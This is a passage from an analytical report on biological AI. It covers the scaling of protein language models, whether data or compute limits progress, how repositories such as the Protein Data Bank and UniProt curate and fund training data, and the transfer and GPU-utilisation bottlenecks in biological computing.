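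To see how much it mattered, the team tried a predictor that used no language model, only a record of which amino acid was at each position. On random splits, it beat predictors that used the AMPLIFY embeddings until there was a large amount of labelled data. The team then used two stricter splits that kept all the mutants at a position together, in either the training set or the test set. One cut the protein into five consecutive segments, and the other distributed its positions among five groups. On these splits, the correlation for the predictor without a language model dropped to about zero. Predictors that used the embeddings still worked, and they improved as they got labels from more segments or groups. The year of the snapshot made no consistent difference. More labels therefore still help under the stricter test, but a laboratory cannot use the figures of 0.52 and 0.675 to judge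 what to expect at positions it has never measured.

More sequences helped most with β-lactamase, an enzyme that protects bacteria from penicillin and has many known relatives. For models without labels, the correlation rose from about 0.25 with the early snapshots to more than 0.6 with the later ones. A predictor trained on a single earlier experiment scored about 0.6 whichever snapshot it used, so one experiment helped about as much as a decade of new sequences. With two or three experiments, it beat every model without labels. But the four β-lactamase experiments measured nearly the same mutations, so the predictor's training data already included results for most of the mutants in the test. Some of the 0.6 correlation therefore reflects agreement between laboratories.

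### What larger models do better

The AMPLIFY versions were all the same size, so they can't show whether a bigger model would have made better use of the sequences. For predicting mutations, making models bigger seems to stop helping beyond a certain point. The computational biologist Pascal Notin found that performance levels off after about 1 billion parameters and declines after 5 billion, according to a blog post by arogozhnikov (2026) in *protein lms*. Simple methods that combine a protein's known relatives with its structure beat models with billions of parameters. Evo 2 is near the bottom of the leaderboard for this task, despite its size and the huge amount of DNA it was trained on.

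*Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a convincing explanation of why larger models can be worse at predicting the effects of mutations. A model's scores are most useful when it gives the natural protein a moderate probability. If the probability is extremely high, almost every mutation scores equally badly, and the scores no longer separate harmless changes from harmful ones. Larger models tend to assign higher probabilities, so they are more likely to have this problem. They may contain as much information about the protein as smaller models do, but the raw probability has become a poor way to extract it.

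If so, some laboratory data might restore the knowledge, and *Introducing ProGen3* (2025), from the protein-design company Profluent, reports roughly this. The largest ProGen3 model has 46 billion parameters and was trained on 1.5 trillion amino acids. The correlation between its predictions and measured results rose from 0.33 to 0.67 after Profluent adjusted it with a limited amount of laboratory data, and larger models gained the most. How far the gain would extend to unmeasured positions depends on how Profluent split the data into training and test sets.

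Evidence is mixed on whether larger models still do better after fine-tuning. *Boosting In-Silicon Directed Evolution with Fine-Tuned Protein Language Model and Tree Search* (2025) describes a system that uses ESM-2 to choose mutations for improving a protein. Without fine-tuning, larger versions of ESM-2 generally did better. But on most tasks, a version with 35 million parameters, fine-tuned on sequences of the target protein's relatives, beat even the untuned version with 15 billion. After fine-tuning, size had little effect. Biologists can often get these unlabelled sequences from public databases, so fine-tuning a small model is an accessible alternative to using a large one.

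Scale has a clearer benefit when the task is to invent proteins. Counting only designs that differed substantially from one another, ProGen3's largest model generated 59% more proteins than the version with 3 billion parameters and almost three times as many as the one with 339 million. It also regularly produced members of protein families that the smaller models never did. When Profluent tested some of the proteins in the laboratory, cells typically produced those from models of all sizes in amounts similar to natural proteins. The extra compute therefore increased variety without obviously increasing the share of designs that cells can make. Profluent sells access to its models and has an interest in showing that larger ones are better, but the pattern is believable, because a large model can represent rare families that a small one has no room for.

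Evo 2 can be defended on similar grounds. The leaderboard tests proteins, and Evo 2 was trained mostly on DNA that protein models can't use. No protein language model, however well tuned, could have designed the bacteriophage genomes that worked in Arc's tests. But Evo 2 was also trained on more and broader data than protein models, so its successes are hard to credit to computing power alone.

### Where each resource is scarce

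Epoch AI judges that a lack of data limits biological AI more than a lack of computing power does. It says this in passing, to explain why its 2026 database puts less emphasis on computing power, and gives no supporting analysis. The judgement holds much better for some kinds of model than for others.

Lack of data is least of a constraint for models trained on raw DNA. Evo 2 made little more than one pass through its data and read about 230 letters per parameter, compared with the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter for English text. To use that much data at the English ratio, Arc would have needed a model with about 465 billion parameters and 12 times as much compute, which would cost some $50 million even at the cheaper GPU price and 40% utilisation. A letter of DNA carries much less information than a word of English, so the best ratio for DNA could easily be several times higher.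 Even so, the cost of compute is likely to limit developers of DNA models before the supply of data does.

For protein sequences, whether data or compute is the tighter limit depends on how much compute the developer has. Profluent's curated dataset contains 1.1 trillion amino acids, perhaps the largest of its quality when the company released ProGen3. On Cheng's curve for next-letter models, the best model size for a single pass through that dataset is about 57 billion parameters, which would take 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train. That is less than half of what ESM3 used. The estimate extrapolates Cheng's curve far beyond the training runs it was fitted to, but it suggests that the richest developers already have enough compute to use all the good sequences available. A university group with 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP would need only about 35 billion amino acids, and public databases have many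 times more than that. Compute is therefore the tighter limit for such a group when it trains a base model, although it can usually avoid the problem by downloading one.

Specialised sequence models run out of data much earlier. An antibody has two kinds of chain, heavy and light, and a model needs both from the same cell to learn how they fit together. *Data-optimal scaling of paired antibody language models* describes 15 models, one for each combination of five model sizes and three amounts of data. It estimates that matching the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 would take about 5.5 million paired sequences, and concludes that data are the main limit on such models. Using larger general protein models doesn't make up for the shortage. *Fitness Landscape for Antibodies 2* tested protein models on properties that decide whether an antibody can become a drug, and model size made no difference for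 binding or clumping and only a marginal difference for heat resistance.

*ProteomeLM* ran into the same limit. It processes all of an organism's proteins together, so its 160 million training proteins give it only 31,000 organisms to learn from. Performance improved as the model grew to 112 million parameters, but a version with 328 million did no better and sometimes did worse. Its developers saw the same behaviour when they changed the number and width of the layers, and concluded that they needed more data.

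The evidence is less settled for small molecules. *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) cites work in which common measures of training progress were only weakly related to the quality of the molecules a model generated. Buying more GPUs to lower the loss may therefore do little to improve the molecules. The paper also cites a study of searches for promising drug candidates, in which returns diminished with scale and the variety of the data mattered.

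Models that predict protein structures depend on data from slow experiments. The Protein Data Bank, the most widely used training dataset in Epoch AI's database, holds only about 250,000 measured structures, and 159 models rely on it. A company with ten times as many GPUs still starts from the same public structures as everyone else. More computing power does let it predict more structures and test more designs, and this work filled Bristol Myers Squibb's first cluster to capacity.

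Cell models that predict the effect of a drug have perhaps the most basic shortage, a lack of data from treated cells. A developer can collect more cells from healthy tissue and train a larger model on them, but those cells contain no direct information about what the drug does. Because the treated and untreated cells are always different cells, differences between laboratories or batches can also look like effects of the drug. More GPU time can't separate the two if every treated cell came from one batch and every untreated cell from another. Researchers have to treat and sequence more cells, alongside proper controls.

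## How biological measurements become training data

New measurements help other groups' models only if someone turns them into machine-readable files and describes them well enough for other researchers to use. Much of this work happens in repositories. The Protein Data Bank (PDB), the collection of measured structures AlphaFold learned from, has done it since 1971, longer than any other open digital archive in biology.

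### From the instrument to a public entry

About four-fifths of the PDB's structures come from X-ray crystallography. A laboratory grows crystals of a protein, fires X-rays at them and records how the rays scatter. Software uses the scattering to calculate a map of where the electrons are, and researchers fit the protein's atoms into the map. The atom positions that an AI model learns from are therefore the researchers' interpretation of the measurement, and may be wrong.

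Researchers send the positions to the PDB through a shared online system, and a centre in the United States, Britain, Japan or China processes them, depending on where the researchers work. The US centre, RCSB PDB, reports that the partners received a record 20,975 structures in 2025.

The files have to be in a format that everyone can read. The PDB's first standard format, designed in 1976 around punch cards, could number only 99,999 atoms, so the largest structures didn't fit. In 2014 the archive adopted a format without this limit as its master format (Berman and Burley, *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, 2025). Formats still cause trouble for nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a method that measures proteins in solution, because laboratories upload files in the formats of their own software. From February 2027 the PDB will accept NMR data only as one combined file in either of two standard formats,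 according to RCSB PDB's *Harmonization of NMR Data Deposition* (2026).

Software then checks whether the arrangement of atoms is chemically plausible and whether it fits the measurements. Depositors did not have to include the measurements until 2008 for crystallography, 2010 for NMR and 2016 for electron microscopy, so it may be impossible to check the fit for some older entries.

Finally, expert curators compare the protein's sequence with sequence databases, make atom names consistent and add notes, for example on mutations that cause disease. The PDB releases new entries every week. Each entry comes with a quality report, so developers can leave poor structures out of a training set.

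### How errors get into training sets

The description that goes with a measurement, known as metadata, is easy to leave incomplete because the people who made the measurement already know what they did. Until 2026, for example, ChEMBL, a database of how small molecules act on proteins, had no systematic way to mark experiments on a new class of drugs that make a cell destroy a protein instead of just blocking it. For its 37th release, ChEMBL (2026) marked about 29,000 such results, including some 3,000 already in the database. A model trained on an earlier release could easily have treated destroying a protein and blocking it as the same effect.

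Missing metadata can also get a sequence removed from a database. UniProt, the main public catalogue of proteins, planned to start removing proteins in October 2025 if their source organism had no formal classification. These sequences may be accurate, but UniProt can't determine which species they come from.

This was part of a much larger removal of near-duplicates. Laboratories sequence the same few microbes again and again, and UniProt's expert-reviewed section alone has proteins from more than a dozen strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Near-duplicates waste computing power in training, and they cause data leakage when copies end up in both the training set and the test set.

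UniProt's *Capturing the Diversity of Life* (2025) describes how the database chooses which genomes to keep. Software clusters similar proteins within a species, then groups the genomes whose proteins fall mostly into the same clusters, and keeps one or a few genomes for each species. UniProt expected to cover 34% more species with up to 43% fewer proteins. But a biologist studying why one strain resists an antibiotic may need the variants that the software removes. These stay available in a separate archive, UniParc, but with less annotation.

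Changes this large make it important to record which release a model was trained on. According to ELIXIR's *Redefining UniProt reference proteomes and upcoming changes in UniProtKB*, the removal was due to finish after the first half of 2026, so "trained on UniProt" could refer to very different datasets in 2025 and 2027. Spinner and colleagues could compare 14 years of protein sequences only because UniProt had kept its old releases.

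Differences between laboratories, or batch effects, are harder to remove than duplicates. Macinchem's *ChEMBL 37 is out* (2026) lists 24.5 million results from 1.97 million assays (tests run under one set of conditions). With about 12 results per assay, any large training set drawn from ChEMBL combines thousands of experiments. The amount of a compound needed to block an enzyme depends partly on how much of the enzyme's substrate (the molecule it normally acts on) is in the tube, so two careful laboratories can get different numbers for the same compound. Such differences may also partly explain why a predictor trained on one β-lactamase experiment matched the others only moderately well.

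Some labels are software predictions rather than measurements. DDBJ's *UniProt Release 2026_01* (2026) counts 203 million entries, of which experts had reviewed 574,627, or about one in 350. Software annotated the rest, mostly by comparing them with proteins that biologists already understand. If the software labels a protein a kinase because it resembles a known kinase, a model trained on that label learns to imitate the software. The model will then score very well on test proteins that the same software labelled, even where those labels are wrong.

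Expert-reviewed data can still include predictions. According to Expasy's *UniProtKB/Swiss-Prot protein knowledgebase release 2026_04 statistics* (2026), researchers have direct evidence of the protein itself for only 21.2% of entries in Swiss-Prot, the reviewed section of UniProtKB. For 66.9%, curators infer that the protein exists because it resembles others. These figures are about whether a protein exists, not what it does, but Swiss-Prot's descriptions of function also combine experimental results with predictions.

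Structures now raise the same issue, because predictions far outnumber measurements. The US centre's website offers more than a million predicted structures alongside the measured ones. According to Liang and Zardecki (2025) in *RCSB Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, it clearly labels each kind, and users can exclude either from a search. But about 500 other resources redistribute PDB data, and a label can get lost when someone copies a file.

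Training a model on predictions can be reasonable if its developers know which examples are predictions, as Google DeepMind did when it trained AlphaFold2 partly on confident predictions from an earlier version of the model. The National Academies warn that when nobody knows, errors can compound, as one model's mistakes enter the databases and the next model learns from them. They recommend recording the provenance of each item, meaning who produced it and with which tools.

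### What the Protein Data Bank produced, and what it costs

At first, depositing structures was voluntary. It took time and helped researchers' rivals, and by the 1980s it was clear that valuable data would be lost. The biophysicist Fred Richards and colleagues organised a petition to make deposit a condition of publication. The International Union of Crystallography published guidelines in 1989, and most journals and many funders eventually required deposit. *FAIR data for optical tweezers experiments* also says that deposit became normal because of pressure from scientists, enforced by journals and grant agencies. The archive reached 10,000 structures by 1999 and 100,000 by 2014, and *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* reports more than 260,000 today.

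AlphaFold needed the archive's structures for training and new measurements to show that it worked. AlphaFold2 became well known in 2020 through CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet released, so no team can have trained on the answers. Berman and Burley note that all three winners of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, two of whom won for AlphaFold2, acknowledged the PDB's role. AlphaFold2's competitors had the same archive, so the data can't explain why it beat them, but even a better method would have had little to learn from if crystallographers had not shared their structures.

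Berman and Burley also calculated what the US centre spent on each part of its work in 2023.

| Work | Budget | Amount of work | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking and curating new structures | $2.8 million | 6,698 structures | About $420, once |
| Preserving the archive | $2.2 million | 214,070 structures | About $10 a year |
| Distributing the data | $2.5 million | 8.2 million internet addresses | About 30 cents a year |

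They estimate that it would cost about $21 billion to measure all the structures again. Such estimates assume an average of $100,000 per structure, according to RCSB PDB's *Impact*. The total is very rough, since nobody would pay to repeat every near-duplicate. The budget in the table also leaves out the centres in other countries. Burley directs the US centre, and Berman co-founded the PDB. But even if measuring a structure cost a tenth as much, checking and curating it would add only about 4% to that cost.

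### How the main repositories compare

Epoch AI's 2026 database has information about the training data of 1,009 of the models it lists. The last column of the table shows how many of these 1,009 models used each repository. The Human Cell Atlas is an international project that combines measurements of gene activity in single cells.

| Repository | Size | Labels | Upkeep | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
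| Protein Data Bank | More than 260,000 structures | Atom positions fitted to measurements | Experts check every entry | 159 |
| UniProt | 203 million proteins in January 2026, before the removals were complete | Experts reviewed about 0.3%, and software labelled the rest | Numbered releases, with constant revision of the reviewed entries | 93 |
| ChEMBL | 2.9 million compounds and 24.5 million results | Measured effects of compounds | Curators extract results from papers and add other datasets | 69 |
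| Sequence Read Archive | More than 50 petabytes of raw DNA and RNA sequence | Mostly the depositor's description of the sample | The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs it with cloud companies | No figure given |
| Human Cell Atlas | Tens of millions of cells | Cell types, usually assigned by analysing gene activity | Researchers combine datasets from many laboratories | No figure given |

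These counts understate how much the field relies on UniProt. ESM-2 was trained on UniProt's sequences, so the 58 models fine-tuned from it depend on UniProt too, whether or not their developers list it as a source.

A repository's size in bytes is a poor guide to its usefulness for training. The Sequence Read Archive is roughly 36,000 times the size of the PDB, which took up 1.4 terabytes in 2023. But the archive holds the short fragments sequencing machines produce, and somebody has to assemble them into genes or genomes before most models can learn much from them. The PDB's depositors and curators have already done the equivalent work on its entries.

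The labels in ChEMBL come from measurements, but most pairs of compound and target have none. Its 2.9 million compounds and 18,552 targets (mostly proteins) make about 54 billion possible pairs. Even if every result covered a different pair, fewer than one pair in 2,000 would have a measurement. The gaps aren't random, because chemists test the compounds they expect to work and publish the interesting results.

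The Human Cell Atlas has many more examples, but they are vulnerable to batch effects. Cells switch on stress genes while technicians break up the tissue, so two laboratories that handle the same organ differently can record different gene activity. Software can adjust for this, but if each laboratory studied a different disease, it may also remove some of the real differences between the diseases.

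### Why FAIR data may not be ready for AI

Most repositories aim to follow the FAIR principles, which a large group of researchers published in 2016. FAIR stands for four properties:

- **Findable**: each dataset has a permanent identifier and a searchable description.
- **Accessible**: people and software can retrieve it by a standard method, which may include a login or an approval process.
- **Interoperable**: it uses shared formats and vocabularies, so it can be combined with other data.
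- **Reusable**: it has a clear licence and enough information about its origins for others to use it properly.

FAIR data need not be open. A hospital can meet all four principles and still refuse most requests for patients' records.

The principles also don't require a dataset to suit machine learning. AI-ready data also need consistent labels, few duplicates and a sensible division into training and test sets. The PDB is one of the most FAIR biological archives, but *Reformulation of the protein databank for real-time search* argues that its original design limits large-scale data mining. It was built for storing structures and looking them up one at a time. Someone who wants to find every place in the archive where a protein chain bends at a particular angle has to process the files first.

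The necessary preparation also depends on the model. A developer predicting the shapes of single proteins might remove the small molecules from PDB files, while one predicting how drugs bind needs them. A repository can do the checking and labelling that everyone needs, but it can't produce one dataset that is ready for every purpose. Preparing data from an archive as large as the Sequence Read Archive also takes a lot of computing power. Researchers can rent cloud computers where the data are stored, but the National Academies point out that they need the budget for the computation.

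### Who pays for free data

The PDB is in a relatively strong position. Rutgers' *As the Protein Data Bank Thrives, Its Funding Is Renewed* reports that the US centre has $49.4 million in federal funding through 2028, up 44% before inflation from $34.3 million for 2019 to 2023. But its workload is growing too. Annual deposits worldwide rose by 23% between 2023 and 2025, and RCSB PDB reports that users worldwide downloaded more than 4.7 billion files in 2025, up from 3.1 billion in 2023.

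Smaller databases are less secure. For *Sustainability during instability*, Imker (2025) interviewed people from nine long-running databases that had received US federal money, including OMIM, a catalogue of human genes and inherited diseases. They reported sudden cuts in support and more competition for grants, and said staff were putting their energy into finding money. They expected closures to make data harder to get and to scatter the experts who understand the data. Nine databases are too few to show how common the cuts are, and their staff stand to benefit if the findings lead to more funding. But interviewees from two of the nine asked to stay anonymous, which suggests they were worried.

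The cuts also affected software for preparing data. In 2025 the NIH ended a grant to Sean Eddy, a Harvard biologist whose tools scientists around the world use to compare DNA and protein sequences. AlphaFold2 uses one of them to find related proteins. Eddy told Texas Public Radio that almost all of his laboratory's staff of more than a dozen had gone (*Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science*, 2026). The tools still work, but far fewer people are left to maintain them.

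Congress rejected the administration's proposed cuts to the NIH in February 2026 and kept its budget at $47.2 billion, but groups that need a new grant still face a shortage. *Facing the New Reality of NIH Funding* (2026), an opinion piece in The Scientist, explains that the agency is moving towards paying for several years of a project at once. Each award then uses more of the year's budget, so the agency makes fewer new ones.

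In October 2026 the European Commission set aside €30 million for UniProt, €19 million for GENCODE, which maps the genes in human and mouse DNA, and €8 million for Europe PMC, a library of research papers. The money is for the European Bioinformatics Institute, which manages all three with partners (Allueva y Álava, 2026, *European Commission grants €57 million to critical open data resources*). The Brussels Times' *EU invests €65m to bolster key biotech data amid funding vulnerabilities* adds that the grants still had to pass an evaluation, and that other repositories could compete for a further €8 million. The Commission's reason was that some of these resources depended on short-term money from many funders. The further €8 million is a small amount for the other repositories, given that the institute alone runs more than 30 open data resources.

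These resources need rescuing despite their value because each country gets the same data whether or not it pays, and so is tempted to let others pay. Suppose a database costs €10 million a year and is worth €2 million a year to each of 20 countries. Together they gain €40 million, but any country that paid for it alone would lose €8 million. Companies face the same temptation. Most large drug companies keep a copy of the PDB on their own computers, where the archive can't count how often they use it.

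Charging users would bring in money, but almost any fee would turn people away, even though serving another visitor costs the PDB's US centre only about 30 cents a year. Fees would also make it hard for other databases to republish the data, and for developers to download all of it and train on it.

Research grants are also a poor fit for repositories, because they usually reward new discoveries and most of a repository's work is upkeep. In its November 2026 release, Swiss-Prot gained only 332 sequences, but its staff and software revised the annotations of 506,048 existing entries.

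### Data that companies keep

Drug companies hold a lot of data that public models can't learn from. Berman and Burley estimate that the companies have at least 100,000 unpublished crystal structures of proteins with small molecules attached, which is more than a third of the size of the whole PDB. These structures matter a great deal because they show how possible drugs fit their targets. Berman and Burley argue that companies could release many of them without hurting their shareholders.

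The gain from 100,000 structures might be smaller than it appears, because they could cover a fairly small set of proteins. A company working on one drug often measures the same protein with dozens of slightly different molecules. A model would still learn from these structures how a small change to a molecule affects its fit, which a chemist needs to know. Companies also have records of failed compounds, which would help fill the gap left by papers that report mostly successes.

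A company that releases its data pays for the legal review and the preparation, while its competitors share the benefits. Yet companies gain a lot from public structures. The PDB had structures for about 88% of the targets of 171 small-molecule drugs that US regulators approved between 2010 and 2018. Public projects could produce some of the missing data instead. EMBL, the European laboratory that runs the bioinformatics institute, announced one such project, LIGAND-AI, in January 2026.

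Donated structures would also cost the PDB money. Checking and curating 100,000 of them at the 2023 cost of $420 each would take $42 million, more than four years of the US centre's current funding. Large batches of similar structures would probably be cheaper to process, but the archive would still need extra money from the companies or governments.

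## Getting data to the processors and keeping the processors busy

A research group with a good dataset and plenty of GPUs can still make slow progress if the data is in another country or if the GPUs sit idle most of the time while the next batch of files loads.

### Moving 50 petabytes

The Sequence Read Archive holds more than 50 petabytes of raw sequence. A petabyte is a million gigabytes and each byte is 8 bits, so copying the archive means sending 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> bits. On a connection of 100 gigabits a second, this would take:

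4 × 10<sup>17</sup> ÷ 10<sup>11</sup> = 4 million seconds, or about 46 days

Downloading 50 petabytes at 10 gigabits a second would take 463 days, assuming that the connection runs at full speed day and night and nobody else needs it. Terra's *Overview*, a guide for users of a biomedical cloud platform, gives Google's charge for large downloads as $0.08 per gigabyte, or $4 million for 50 petabytes. Google charges nothing for the transfer if the user processes the data on Google's computers in the region where it is stored.

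In 2016, Xiao, Yaschenko and Sherry of the NIH complained in *Human genome meeting 2016* that every group had to download its data before starting work, which caused delays and forced groups to buy storage. By 2020 the NIH's National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), which runs the archive, had moved it to commercial clouds, where researchers can rent processors near the data. According to *The international nucleotide sequence database collaboration*, NCBI wanted to improve access and reduce users' computing costs, while its European and Japanese partners preferred to keep their copies on their own machines.

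Several parties now share the costs. Slides from an NIH working group list about 54 petabytes on Amazon's cloud, including about 30 in cold storage, which is cheap but slow to read. Amazon hosts a standardised version of the data free of charge to the NIH and users, and presumably gains when those users rent its computers. Users pay for the computing, but *SRA End User Cloud Access Costs* gives no typical figure because the amount varies so much with the research. Anyone who needs the original files from cold storage also pays to store the restored copy and to move it out of the cloud. EMBL-EBI's *Data transfer from NCBI cold storage buckets* mentions a limit of 5 terabytes from cold storage in any 30 days, a rate at which a petabyte would take about 16 years.

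Putting computers beside the archive is therefore most useful to groups that can pay for cloud computing. A group with free computing time on a university or national supercomputer still has to transfer the data there.

### Shrinking the archive

Another solution is to make the data smaller. In *Logan*, Chikhi, Lemane and colleagues did this for nearly all the public sequences in the archive as of December 2023. Sequencing machines read the same stretch of DNA many times in short, overlapping fragments. The team's software joined the overlapping fragments within each sample and stored the result in two forms. Unitigs stop wherever the fragments differ, so they preserve nearly all the genetic variation. Contigs continue past these differences by using the most likely version, which makes them longer and better for finding genes.

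| Data | Size | Time at 100 gigabits a second | Time at 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The archive as stored in the cloud | 50 petabytes | 46 days | 463 days |
| Public sequences, December 2023 | 19 petabytes | 18 days | 176 days |
| Logan unitigs | 2.18 petabytes | 2 days | 20 days |
| Logan contigs | 0.31 petabytes | 7 hours | 3 days |

The second row is smaller than the first partly because the cloud holds both original files and standardised versions. Chikhi and colleagues describe the compression as more than 100-fold, but that figure is for the contigs relative to uncompressed text. The contigs are about 60 times smaller than the 19 petabytes that people would otherwise download, and the unitigs are about 9 times smaller.

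Even the unitigs leave out any 31-letter sequence that appears only once in a sample, since most of these are machine errors. A biologist looking for a mutation in a few rare cells may still need the original fragments.

The assembly took about 30 million CPU-hours (a CPU is a general-purpose processor). A 64-core server would have needed more than 50 years, but the team finished in about 30 hours by using up to 2.18 million cores in the cloud. Other groups don't have to repeat this work, because anyone can download the results without an account. A thorough search, which compares one sequence with all the contigs, still costs about $10,000 according to Faure in *Logan project*, although a free website finds close matches within minutes.

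Logan can also improve predictions from existing models. For 100 viral proteins, adding related sequences from Logan raised the average confidence score of the predicted structures from 46.7 to 88.6 out of 100. The score is the model's own estimate of its accuracy, so laboratories would still have to check the structures.

### Where a job stalls inside the machine

Once the data are on the right computer, they still have to pass through several parts of it. The files are usually stored on a file system that all the nodes share. CPUs read the files into memory, unpack them and convert them into numbers. The GPU copies a batch of those numbers into its own, smaller memory and does the calculations. If several GPUs are training one model, they exchange corrections over the network before starting the next batch. A delay at any of these steps leaves the GPUs idle.

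Storage often causes trouble in biology because the data come as huge numbers of small files. Opening a file means looking it up in the file system's index, and thousands of processes doing this at once can overload the index. *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows* (Alnasir, 2026) recommends packing the data into larger files that software can read in chunks, and copying them once to a drive inside the node so that the job doesn't read from shared storage on every pass through the data.

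Preparing the data can be slow too. *BioNeMo Framework* (St. John, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes NVIDIA's free software for training biological models. Its loader for single-cell data reads a compact format directly from disk and ran 1.1 to 2.75 times as fast as a comparable loader. The software also uses GPU memory more efficiently, so an A100, the predecessor of the H100, could process 46 protein sequences at a time instead of 16.

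Some delays come from how researchers request machines. Processing images from an electron microscope, for example, begins with corrections that run on CPUs. A researcher who reserves GPUs for the whole job leaves them idle during these steps, so Alnasir advises requesting hardware separately for each step.

### Pathology images on Frontier

*Decoupled I/O-Dominant Pipelines for Large-Scale Whole-Slide Image Embedding Extraction* (Chandrashekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured these delays on the Frontier supercomputer, using microscope images of 4,185 tissue samples from a childhood cancer programme. Such images can have tens of billions of pixels, so software first cuts them into small squares called patches. A model turns each patch into an embedding, and a database stores the embeddings so that researchers can search for similar tissue. The images produced 414 million patches, of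 which 170 million contained more than white background.

The team ran the three steps separately, so that each could use suitable hardware. For the cutting step, they compared patches 224 and 256 pixels wide. The larger patches produced 23% fewer files but almost the same number of bytes, and the step took 11% to 16% less time, so the number of files mattered. Running four times as many CPU processes made the cutting only about 1.7 times as fast.

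The patches don't depend on one another, so 40 GPUs should produce embeddings almost 40 times as fast as one GPU. The table shows how far the three models fell short of that speedup.

| Model | Speed-up with 16 GPUs | Speed-up with 40 GPUs | Time spent reading and writing files, 40 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPT | 4.7 times | 7.2 times | 15.0% |
| H-Optimus-0 | 5.4 times | 7.7 times | 15.5% |
| Virchow2 | 8.0 times | 11.9 times | 12.9% |

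Chandrashekar and colleagues explain this with a simple formula. Suppose there are N patches of B bytes each, the GPUs can process R patches a second, and storage can deliver W bytes a second. Then:

time = the larger of N/R and N × B/W

If each patch takes 50 kilobytes and storage delivers 50 megabytes a second, only 1,000 patches can arrive each second. Ten GPUs that each process 100 patches a second would use them all, so adding an eleventh would not speed up processing.

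The formula leaves out the number of files, which the cutting test showed to be important. Storage can't explain the whole shortfall if the percentages in the table are right. Eliminating 15% of the running time would make a job at most about 18% faster, but with 40 GPUs the models ran at between a fifth and a third of the ideal speed. Some of the remaining loss probably came from starting the software, merging the results and waiting for the slowest GPU to finish. GPU capacity was not the main limit, because going from 16 GPUs to 40 raised the speed by only about half.

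In the last step, eight nodes loaded about 170 million embeddings into the database in 21 minutes, compared with an estimated 128 minutes for one node. The study doesn't compare the three separate steps with an ordinary combined pipeline, so it doesn't show how much time separating them saved. But a hospital without a supercomputer could search the finished database without processing the images again.

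### Choosing machines for biological software

Many AI projects also need software that isn't AI. Sinclair and colleagues' binder-design system relied partly on simulations of how atoms move. In *Engineering Supercomputing Platforms for Biomolecular Applications*, Welch, Laughton and colleagues (2025) tested five programs for such simulations, mainly on four supercomputing systems in Britain and Finland. Each simulation contained between 21,000 and 3 million atoms.

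NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU and is sold for AI, ran the simulations about ten times as fast as the older V100, though some of the gain may have come from newer software. Centres that buy machines for AI can therefore use them for simulation too. But the GH200 has a different type of CPU from most servers, and RELION, the most widely used program for processing electron microscope images, couldn't run on it.

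Welch and colleagues report that AMD's GPUs cost around half as much as NVIDIA's for the same performance but need more work from programmers and system administrators. One of the five programs could not run on the AMD system, and another produced random jumps in energy in one simulation, a sign of calculation errors. Welch and colleagues recommend buying a mix of hardware and including the cost of support staff when comparing prices.

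They also recommend running most simulations on a single GPU, because only simulations of more than about 10 million atoms run well on several, and researchers usually need many repeats of a smaller one. A laboratory with eight GPUs will normally get more done by running eight simulations at once, one on each. On one CPU-based machine, spreading a simulation across many nodes could triple its energy use, but the standard queue encouraged this by allowing jobs to use up to 1,024 nodes for no more than 24 hours.

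Even one GPU can be more than a simulation needs. The largest test used only a few gigabytes of GPU memory, while current data-centre GPUs have at least 40. Administrators can split a GPU into several virtual ones. This didn't slow down the program AMBER, but it did slow down another, GROMACS.

In Britain, support staff at HECBioSim, a consortium that distributes time on national machines for biomolecular simulation, match each project to suitable hardware, install software and train users. Welch and colleagues report that this support raised use of the consortium's computing time from about 70% to 97%, which is 39% more computing from the same allocation. Some of these researchers work with HECBioSim and want its funding to continue, and other changes may have contributed to the increase. But even half that gain would be valuable, since it needed no new processors.

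### What higher utilisation is worth

A GPU can be in use for 97% of the available hours and still do much less arithmetic than it could. Utilisation captures this second kind of waste. For a typical language model:

utilisation = 6 × parameters × tokens per second ÷ (number of GPUs × full speed of each)

St. John and colleagues report a utilisation of 59.2% with BioNeMo, compared with 40.1% for a standard library. They measured this on one A100 training the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2, with each program using the largest batch that fitted in memory. They also trained a version with 3 billion parameters on 256 A100s at about 60% utilisation. At that rate, training on a trillion tokens would take 4.2 days, compared with 8.8 days using other software.

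NVIDIA got these good results by testing its own software on its own chips, with a standard model that suits them. The H100s were harder to keep busy than the A100s. Utilisation for the larger model was 49.1% on 16 H100s, compared with 62.3% on 16 A100s. The H100s still finished sooner because their peak speed is about three times as high. A laboratory with an unusual model or slow storage would probably get lower utilisation.

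Suppose a laboratory has eight GPUs at 30% utilisation. They do as much work as 2.4 GPUs would at full speed (8 × 0.3). Raising utilisation to 50% increases this to 4 (8 × 0.5), so a job that took ten days now takes six. To get the same result at 30%, the laboratory would need:

4 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 13.3 GPUs

That is 5.3 more GPUs, so the laboratory would have to buy six. Renting 5.3 H100s all year at the October price of $2.74 an hour would cost about $128,000. Utilisation might also fall as the laboratory added GPUs. If slow storage caused the 30% utilisation, the new GPUs would mostly wait for data, like the old ones, as happened in the Frontier study.

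### The help that small laboratories lack

Someone has to find out why the GPUs are idle and fix it, and few biology laboratories employ anyone who can. Even installing the software can be difficult. RELION needed several common software libraries that the supercomputers didn't provide, and two of the machines blocked downloads that are part of its installation. Containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs, avoid much of this work, but they still have to match the machine's GPU drivers.

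Supercomputing centres have trouble helping everyone because they lose staff to private companies and each field wants different software. *Beyond Pre-Training* (Conciatore, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre is trying to reduce the need for individual help. It gives experienced groups their own area of the system, where they can install the software they want. For others, it is planning a "one-click" service in which a user chooses a base model, uploads a dataset and starts fine-tuning. The service is still exploratory, and making it reliable will be hard because badly chosen settings can damage what the model has already learned. It also can't assess the quality of a biologist's dataset.

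A laboratory with eight GPUs may not have enough work for a full-time engineer, even if the gain from using the GPUs better would cover much of the salary. Several laboratories could share an engineer, much as HECBioSim's users share its specialists.

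## Ways of sharing out computing time

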